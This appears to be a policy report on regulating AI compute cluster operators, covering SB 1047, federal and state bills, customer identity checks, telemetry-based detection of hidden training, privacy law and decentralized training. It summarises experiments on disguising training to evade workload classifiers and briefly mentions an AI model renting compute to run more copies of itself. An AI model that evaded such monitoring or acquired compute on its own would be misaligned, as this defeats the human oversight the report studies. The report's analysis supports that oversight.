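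Legislators removed the pricing duty between July and the final vote, and the passed bill skips from section 22604 to section 22606. The duty had little to do with catastrophic accidents, but it addressed a problem in the market. An operator that also trains its own models, or has invested in a developer, has a reason to give some customers better terms than others. A single public price for a given quantity and quality would have made such favoritism harder. The duty would have been difficult to apply to very large clusters, though, because companies often build them for one customer under a long contract, and there may be no comparable purchase to which a uniform price could apply.

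The most striking change in the table is to the penalty. In July, one clause covered both operators and developers, and neither penalty depended on harm. In less than two months, an operator's maximum fine for a first violation on a $100 million run fell from $10 million to $50,000. Developers' fines stayed at the same percentage but now applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

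The operator duties do not seem to have been central to the fight over SB 1047. In the objections that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that developers would have to judge a model's safety before it existed and might be liable for what other people did with it. Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill, including the operator duties, and objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

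### The federal plan to list clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered operators whether or not they had customers, so Meta would have had to report a cluster that it used only for itself.

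The order counted only machines in a single data center. SB 1047 had no such condition, so it could in principle have treated two neighboring data centers with a fast link between them as one cluster. The other main difference was that the order did not require operators to identify all of their large customers. A regulator looking for an unreported training run would want both the list of clusters that the order would have given the government and the customer records that SB 1047 would have given operators.

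The Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules under the order. In January 2024, it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have gone to the government automatically, usually within 15 days. (How well this kind of rule deals with foreign developers is a separate question, and later bills have returned to it.)

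In September 2024, the department proposed the reporting rule for developers and cluster owners that the first section compared with SB 1047. The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they were carrying out a large training run or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Advance notice is valuable because a government that learns of a cluster only after a customer has finished training on it has lost the chance to intervene. The department had tried out a survey earlier that year, but neither set of rules was final when Biden left office.

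President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the instructions to collect reports on clusters and to report foreign training runs. Trump's own 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers was a separate measure. When duties are created by executive order, a new president can withdraw them in a day, and companies that expect this have little reason to build reporting systems early.

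Some senators had tried to put similar duties into law. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI. It would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI to vet their customers and report large acquisitions or uses of the hardware to a federal oversight body. That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*.

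The bill would have placed the new office in the Commerce Department. It included operators of large sites through a "covered data center" category, alongside its categories for advanced models and chips. Romney and Moran are Republicans, Reed and Hassan are Democrats, and King is an independent who sits with the Democrats, so the idea had support from both parties. The senators introduced the bill only two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired.

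### What do the newer laws require of operators?

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but drops the duties for private cluster operators.

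New York took the same approach. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* describes that version as four guardrails "on frontier labs", including publishing a safety plan and holding back unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also put them on compute providers and auditors.

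By October 2026 Illinois had a law as well. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, summarises the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are mostly tasks for a company that knows how its model works and how the model was tested. A cluster operator that rents out machines has little to contribute to a safety framework.

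Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state efforts had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. This shift helps explain why operators disappeared from state legislation. Requiring operators to keep private records on their customers did not fit laws that relied mainly on developers publishing information. Legislators could therefore leave out operator duties without rejecting the case for them.

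Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act fall on "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. The term does not refer to companies that rent out chips. The provider of a very large general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, document the compute used in training, and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". If a cloud company owns that infrastructure, the developer will have to get the necessary protections through its contract. The act does not require cluster operators to identify customers or report their training runs.

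*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious US federal proposals on advanced AI as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the provisions the paper describes would regulate a company for running a large cluster.

The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) supports this reading. The original July version defines 22 terms, including three sizes of developer and the independent organisations that would check the largest ones, but not a computing cluster, a data center or a cloud company. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists three sets of rules that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write within 180 days, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of the independent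 organisations, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three.

Coverage under the FRONTIER Act still depends on compute. The July text defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Larger developers must also meet revenue and spending tests. But the definitions provide no second source for the operation count, such as the records of the company that rented out the chips.

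The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A licence for release does not directly control training, so a developer could still train a model and use it inside the company, where, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some serious risks can arise. A cluster operator's records could help the regulator find such a model.

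The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing cluster operators' help. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for "frontier labs". Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and that AI companies currently write their own rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

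Compute is one of the main inputs, so the government could presumably use this power to limit how much of it a developer uses. It would need to know whether the developer was keeping to the limit. Evaluators inside the company could examine its records and would probably learn more than an outside operator could. For the few well-known developers, this seems a better check than SB 1047's. But evaluators can work only in companies the government has identified. Operators' records would be more useful for finding a developer that has not come forward, or a second cluster that a known developer has not disclosed.

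Other federal proposals also focus on the developer. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, with the state laws and finds that both are built around "frontier developers". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. SB 1047 would have required both the developer and the operator to be able to shut down a model. The operator's ability to do so would be valuable if the developer had lost control of its model or refused to obey an order to shut it down.

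Operators may still end up with some of these duties indirectly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of its unpublished weights, which are usually stored on a cloud company's machines. The developer can pay the operator to meet security requirements written into their contract. This could work well against theft, which the developer also wants to prevent. It is a poor way to uncover the developer's own violations, since a company is unlikely to write a contract that requires its supplier to report them.

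### Stopping construction, or protecting the right to compute

Two other kinds of legislation deal with computing capacity without requiring operators to check their customers. One would stop companies from building new AI data centers, and the other limits how governments may restrict computing.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed the federal moratorium, S. 4214 in the Senate, which would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Besides guarding against dangerous models, they want to protect workers whose jobs AI may replace, prevent data centers from raising household electricity bills and damaging the environment, and keep the gains from going mainly to a few very rich people. Sanders has argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

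A moratorium has a clear advantage over SB 1047's approach because an inspector can see whether a company is constructing a building much more easily than an operator can establish what a customer is training. It would also limit the total supply of compute, which customer checks are not designed to do. But it would treat a data center for medical research or online shopping recommendations the same as one for training the most capable models, if both counted as AI data centers.

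The moratorium would also do little about what existing clusters can produce. At 40% utilisation, a site the size of New Carlisle does 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic in about two days. Someone would still have to oversee existing clusters to prevent dangerous training runs. The moratorium is better suited than any of the operator duties to slowing growth, or to giving communities and Congress time to decide what they want.

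Montana has instead limited government's power to restrict computing. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, requires any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This resembles the strict test that American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. The law's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, presented it as a defence of individual freedom against governments that want control over new technologies. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has offered other states a model version.

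The act connects computing with property and free expression, so its reasoning is close to Mueller's warning about controlling computers in general. It still allows some regulation, such as action against fraud and against nuisances that data centers cause. It also requires a company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. That duty depends on how the company uses AI, not on how many chips it has.

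It is unclear whether a duty like SB 1047's would pass Montana's test. A requirement to ask customers for their names and keep logs might not count as a restriction on computing. A requirement to cut off a customer would be much easier to challenge, and the state would have to show that no milder measure would protect the public. The test would matter most for local governments and state agencies, because Montana's legislature could exempt a later operator law from the act, and the act cannot block a federal law.

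## What can an operator know about a customer's work, and what can it stop?

SB 1047 would have made operators assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, but left the method to them. An operator can measure how much compute a customer uses, and it can usually tell training from inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell what a model is being trained on or whether anyone has tested the model for safety. It can stop any job on its own machines, but it can't stop people from running copies of a model stored elsewhere.

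### What the operator already has

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small compute providers and interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024. The table summarises the data that providers hold and how far customers can distort it.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who is probably behind the account | Yes, much of it |
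| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips are busy and working on one job | Partly, by making the job slower |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | How hard each chip is working, and on what kind of job | Partly, by making the job slower |
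| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is and how the customer trains it | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing data are the hardest to distort because the operator assigns the chips itself. But Ansari notes that one provider's records don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

Providers also meter the data that enter and leave a cluster. A popular chatbot exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training run keeps most of its traffic inside the cluster. A site's total electricity use is less informative because, as Ansari points out, it can't be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence.

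In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, the reports would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and finish dates, and information about the model. Industry groups replied in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers don't readily have information on how their customers train models. This objection is fair, because an operator could only pass on what the customer told it for most of those details.

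### Checking who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out an early design for identity checks. The government would choose a threshold in total operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would convert each customer's chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour) into operations. In Ansari's account of the scheme, a provider gets a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of the threshold.

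For customers that large, providers would gather identifying information, keep records and look for signs of fraud. They would also report any customer that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The government could order them to refuse service to particular customers. None of this requires access to customers' code or data. The automatic reports are the main difference from SB 1047.

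A determined customer can get past a basic check. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article on the constitutional limits of such schemes, mentions customers who lie, use stolen credentials, hide behind a shell company or buy an account that someone else has already verified. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank investigates the people or companies that ultimately own or control a customer (its "beneficial owners") and may commission an intelligence report. Such an investigation would be far too expensive for a customer renting one server, but it would cost little compared with an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

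Resellers are a harder problem because they rent capacity from an operator and sell it to customers the operator may not know. A reseller's account with 20,000 chips could serve 500 small companies or a single developer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their own customers.

Identity checks also suit training better than inference. Training a large model is a long and expensive job for a developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes inference as a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by software, and finds that nobody has worked out how identity checks should work there. The operator's customer is often the developer that serves the model, and the people sending the requests are that developer's customers.

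Egan and Heim add that an AI model might try to rent compute for itself, for instance to run more copies. Identity checks would make this harder, because the provider would confirm that a real person or company is behind each account.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring from usage data what kind of job a customer is running. The crudest method uses only size. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by fast links, and keeps them for months, is much more likely than other customers to be training a large model.

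Better methods distinguish training from inference by the phases of a training step. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's output. In the backward pass, they compute how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. They then update the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes. The weight update is especially distinctive because memory speed limits it, so the arithmetic units do less and the power draw drops.

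Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first run known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out and record the patterns. It would then ask large customers what they are doing, compare their answers with the measurements and investigate doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but caution that researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Also, nobody in those studies was trying to hide what they were running.

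Two experiments in 2026 tested classifiers against people who were trying to hide training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made 1,404 test runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data center chip. Once a second they recorded nine readings the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly labelled about 3% of other runs as training.

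Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. This produced 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference, or imitating cryptocurrency mining. To simulate a new disguise, they trained the classifier without one family and then tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 92.2%. The detection rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families, and about 43% for the hardest one.

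Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured current from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models left out of its training. They also tried four ways of disguising the work, each time training a classifier on three and testing it on the one left out. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48-88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the drop in power during a weight update raised the lower rate to at least 98%.

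In both experiments, the hardest disguise to detect was training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation) and hiding the short updates among long stretches of real inference. This method can modify an existing model but is a poor way to train a large new one. So classification looks more promising for the enormous runs that SB 1047 was mainly about than for the smaller amounts of further training it also covered. Disguises also cut training speed by 28-69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so a developer using them would have to rent more chips or wait longer.

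Both experiments were much smaller than a real cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, with models of up to 21 billion weights. Every training recording in the second experiment contained at least one complete weight update. Updates on a very large model can be more than five seconds apart, so an operator would need longer recordings. But a large run might be easier to spot in other ways, since thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm.

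Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 jobs, and ten of them are undeclared training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each flag goes to a regulator. A flag therefore justifies nothing more drastic than asking the customer a question.

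These results assume that whoever takes the measurements is honest. An operator hiding its own training could replay old readings, because it controls the software that reads the chips. An inspector's probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead explores timing and memory signals that remain available without trusted firmware. The problem is smaller when the operator measures an ordinary customer's work, because it uses its own equipment and has less reason to lie.

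### Estimating how much compute a customer used

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's work took. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), which comes to 60 million chip-hours. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would do:

25,000 x 8.64 million x 0.99 x 10^15 = 2.14 x 10^26 operations

The actual total depends on the utilisation and the number format.

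| Utilisation | Total operations in 16-bit | Total operations in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 x 10^26 | 0.86 x 10^26 |
| 30% | 0.64 x 10^26 | 1.28 x 10^26 |
| 40% | 0.86 x 10^26 | 1.71 x 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.07 x 10^26 | 2.14 x 10^26 |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest, and SB 1047's training threshold of 10^26 operations falls between them. With 16-bit arithmetic, this customer crosses the threshold only if utilisation is above 47%. The operator knows the number of chips and hours almost exactly from its billing records, but it still can't be sure whether the customer trained a covered model.

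Measurements can narrow the range. The H100 has counters that record operations and memory use, so an operator with access to them can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Ansari warns that the counters were designed for debugging and that a hostile operator could tamper with them. Power readings are a rougher guide, since power doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic. The meters may also be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100, the H100's predecessor.

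Even a perfect count would give only a single total for all of the customer's jobs. The operator also needs workload classification to divide that total between them.

A law could avoid much of this difficulty by basing the operator's duty on rented capacity. For example, it could require an identity check and a declaration from anyone who rents more than a set number of H100-hours, with a published conversion for other chips. Some customers who never train a large model would have to fill in a form, but every operator would know whether the duty applied. The developer, which knows the true utilisation, could report the actual total.

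### What stays hidden

An operator cannot reliably infer some of the most important facts about a model from chip-hours or power use. According to Heim and colleagues, these include the training data, the model's architecture, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Two training runs of the same size can look alike from outside even if one uses general text and the other uses biological sequences, which President Biden's executive order treated as a special risk. An operator also cannot see what the developer plans to do with the model.

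An operator could look at a customer's code and data directly, but Heim and colleagues reject this, and the large cloud companies promise not to do it without the customer's consent or a legal obligation. The companies are also increasingly unable to look. Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. A cloud company served with a warrant may therefore have only encrypted data to hand over, though it would still know how many chips the customer rented and how much power they drew.

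The same technology might let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't look into. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model passed a safety test. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program, and the developer loads it into the protected area along with the model. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. The regulator receives the score, the fingerprint and the signature, and can confirm that the agreed program produced that score on a genuine chip, without the regulator or the operator seeing the model's weights.

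Heim and colleagues say that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use by 2024, and that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than about finished models. A signed result also can't prove that the developer didn't do another test or training run elsewhere. Billing records could help by showing how many chip-hours the developer used on a cluster. If the training runs it has proved account for nearly all of those hours, there is little room for a secret run on that cluster.

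### What can a shutdown stop?

Operators can easily cut off a customer, and Heim and colleagues point out that providers already do so routinely. Stopping one model is harder, because the operator can't normally tell which model is running on which chips. If the customer won't help, the operator may have to stop everything the customer is running. The operator can also take smaller steps, such as stopping one suspicious job, reducing the number of chips or slowing the customer's access while it investigates.

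A shutdown is most effective before training finishes. A developer that loses 25,000 chips in the middle of a run can't easily find another 25,000. But developers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights to recover from hardware failures, and they could restart from one of these on another cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Anyone with access could copy it to another site in less than three minutes over a single 100-gigabit line.

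An operator can't recall a copy of a model that exists elsewhere. If the developer also runs the model with a second cloud company, that company has to shut it down too. Shutdown is therefore useful for halting an unfinished training run, or for stopping a misbehaving model that is on a known cluster and hasn't yet spread, but it is a weak remedy for a model that is already widely distributed.

Stopping a customer's work by mistake would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 25,000 H100s cost $50,000 an hour, and the customer also loses any work since its last saved copy. If the chips are serving a finished model, stopping them also harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as a business whose software depends on the model. An interrupted training run can usually resume from a saved copy, but a business can't go back and answer the questions its customers asked during an outage. So it would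 make sense to let an operator pause training on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a service that the public relies on.

### The privacy objection

Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating compute, acknowledge that reports from cloud companies could expose trade secrets and activities that people have a legitimate interest in keeping private. This risk depends heavily on which customers a rule covers.

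The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company, however small. CDT's *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that providers would need to ask Americans for documents such as passports to tell them from foreigners. Many providers would then keep copies to show that they had complied. These copies would tempt hackers, and the customers could include journalists and dissidents. The group also objected to keeping foreign customers' details for two years after they closed their accounts.

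These are good objections to that rule, but they mostly don't apply to a rule for customers with thousands of AI chips. Nearly all such customers are companies, and they have already given their details to the operator in a long contract negotiation. The concern about trade secrets still applies.

If operators have to look at inference, ordinary people's privacy is at stake again, because their questions and the model's answers pass through the operators' machines. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that under American law the government needs a warrant to obtain those questions and answers from a provider.

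### Can American operators give customer records to the government?

The clearest legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a federal statute that covers companies providing computer storage or processing to the public. These companies may not give the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

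Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the department's proposal appeared to conflict with the Act because it would have made cloud companies report a foreign customer's name, address and payment details without a subpoena. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. They wrote that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. They thought the older emergency powers law behind the proposal didn't override the Act either, but allowed that the department might have an explanation it hadn't given.

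The Center for Democracy & Technology reached the same conclusion. It added that a subpoena would be enough for much of the information, though logs of IP addresses might require a court order. But it found no conflict in requiring providers to collect and keep the records, which favours SB 1047's approach of having the operator hold them until someone asks. California's Attorney General would probably still have needed a subpoena to get customers' names, because the federal act also binds state governments.

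Congress could remove the obstacle by adding an exception to the act. The federal plan for companies to report the size and location of their own clusters didn't have this problem because that information isn't a customer record. It is less clear whether a cluster built for a single developer is a service "to the public".

The Constitution sets further limits, which Congress can't change by statute. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Courts have generally held that it doesn't protect information a person voluntarily gives to a company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this to the phone numbers a person dials. Lu concludes that the amount of compute a customer buys and uses is probably unprotected for the same reason. Encrypted training data is different, Lu argues, because the customer has taken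 steps to hide it even from the operator. (Not everyone agrees. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has compared encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't create a right to stop the government from translating it.)

The third-party doctrine has weakened since Lu wrote. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6-3 in Chatrie v. United States in June 2026 that police carry out a search when they use a geofence warrant to get location data for phones that were near a certain place at a certain time, even though a company holds the data. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. A company's chip-hours reveal far less about anyone's private life than a record of where a person has been, so they may well stay unprotected, though customers now have a better basis for arguing otherwise.

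It also matters whether the law requires an operator to search its customers' data. The Fourth Amendment usually doesn't apply when a private company examines what is on its own machines, unless the company is acting for the government. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't acting for the government when it chose to scan for images of child abuse, although the law required it to report any it found. Lu infers that a duty to report training runs the operator already knows about is legally safer than a duty to search customers' data for them.

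The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to report plain facts, such as a customer's name or how much compute the customer used. A duty to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the operator would have to give an opinion that it may have no good basis for. Lu thinks an order to build a tool for breaking customers' encryption would be even more vulnerable, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech. This last argument is less certain, because other scholars think that purely functional code isn't speech, and the best-known dispute, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended before a court settled the question.

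### Which safeguards would help?

Lu recommends limiting the law to objective usage figures and payment details, and limiting which companies it covers. Lu admits that the figures that are easiest to collect aren't the ones most closely related to danger. To find an unreported training run, though, a regulator mostly needs chip-hours and a verified name, and it can then ask the developer about everything else.

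In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) argue that lawmakers should settle in advance who does the checking, what they collect and how they keep it secure. They propose that any monitoring built into chips should record only a few essential facts, and never the training data. One of their examples, whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, is suitably narrow, but another, snapshots of the model's weights, is much too broad. The weights are the most valuable thing a developer owns, and a government store of them would be a target for spies. A developer could instead keep the snapshots itself and give the regulator only digital fingerprints of them, which would let an inspector check later that nobody had altered the snapshots.

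The Center for Democracy & Technology asks providers to destroy identity documents promptly after checking them, and to keep less data for less time. The seven years in SB 1047 is a long time to hold someone's passport details, but a model may cause harm years after its training, and investigators would then want to know who rented the chips. An operator could satisfy both concerns by keeping the company's name and chip-hours for the full period and deleting the personal documents once it has checked them.

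## Can a training run be spread over many small clusters or several providers?

Some developers already train one model on chips at several sites. Covenant-72B, the largest completed run known to have relied on ordinary internet connections, used about 1/200 of the compute that would have made it a covered model under SB 1047. Large companies work at a far greater scale, connecting enormous data centers with private fibre-optic lines. Operator rules are hardest to apply in a case between these two, where a developer splits a large run among several operators and each sees only a modest customer.

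### Why training normally needs fast links

A large training run usually keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. At every step, each copy processes different examples and produces a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. The chips then average the gradients from all the copies and apply the same change to each copy. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

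A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 72 billion weights, at 32 bits per number, it takes up 288 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home or small office, takes about 38 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that ordinary training of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections with an exchange at every step.

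Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how data centers reduce communication delays. Links between chips in the same server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, while links between servers carry tens. Engineers therefore put the work that needs the most communication on the fastest links. But every chip still has to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop the whole job. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s.

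### Training apart, then averaging

The way around slow links is to communicate less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights), each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, before the sites combine their results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a version for language models. One round has four stages:

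1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends these differences to the others.
4. The sites average the differences and apply the result to the starting weights, so that they all have the same model again.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. After H steps, one site has moved it to 0.44 and another to 0.48. These reductions of 0.06 and 0.02 average 0.04, so the new shared weight is 0.46. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, note that adding momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

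The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo worked with H as high as 500 and only a small loss in quality. Later methods cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's 2026 version, also lets the other sites keep training when one is slow or has failed.

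Sites can compress what they send as well. In Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, H was 30, and participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction of 146 times. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later rounds. An upload of 288 gigabytes at every step became an upload of about 2 gigabytes every 30 steps, which takes 16 seconds at one gigabit per second. (Each participant also had to download the others' updates.)

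These savings make training less efficient, because copies of the model diverge when they train separately and averaging them doesn't fully correct for this. Epoch AI cites an earlier study of DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the pattern continued, training on 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training on one. In newer work at Google, Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight separate groups of chips, and the models did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. The loss of efficiency at hundreds of billions of weights, or with many more sites, is still uncertain.

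### What have people trained this way?

The table lists some of the main public results. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Total operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 x 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 x 10^23 | 2.9% |
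| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 x 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest test | 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 0.3 x 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.26 x 10^23 | 0.3% |

The last column uses the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

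Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for seven. The model was weak for its size. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it answered 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A conventionally trained Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion weights scored 41.7%. Psyche Consilience, despite its 40 billion weights, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

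Covenant-72B was much better, scoring 67.1% on MMLU against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't well controlled, because the models were also trained on different data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says about 20 participants contributed, each with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and compares the result to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. So low-communication training can produce a competent model, but Covenant-72B was two or three years behind the leading ones.

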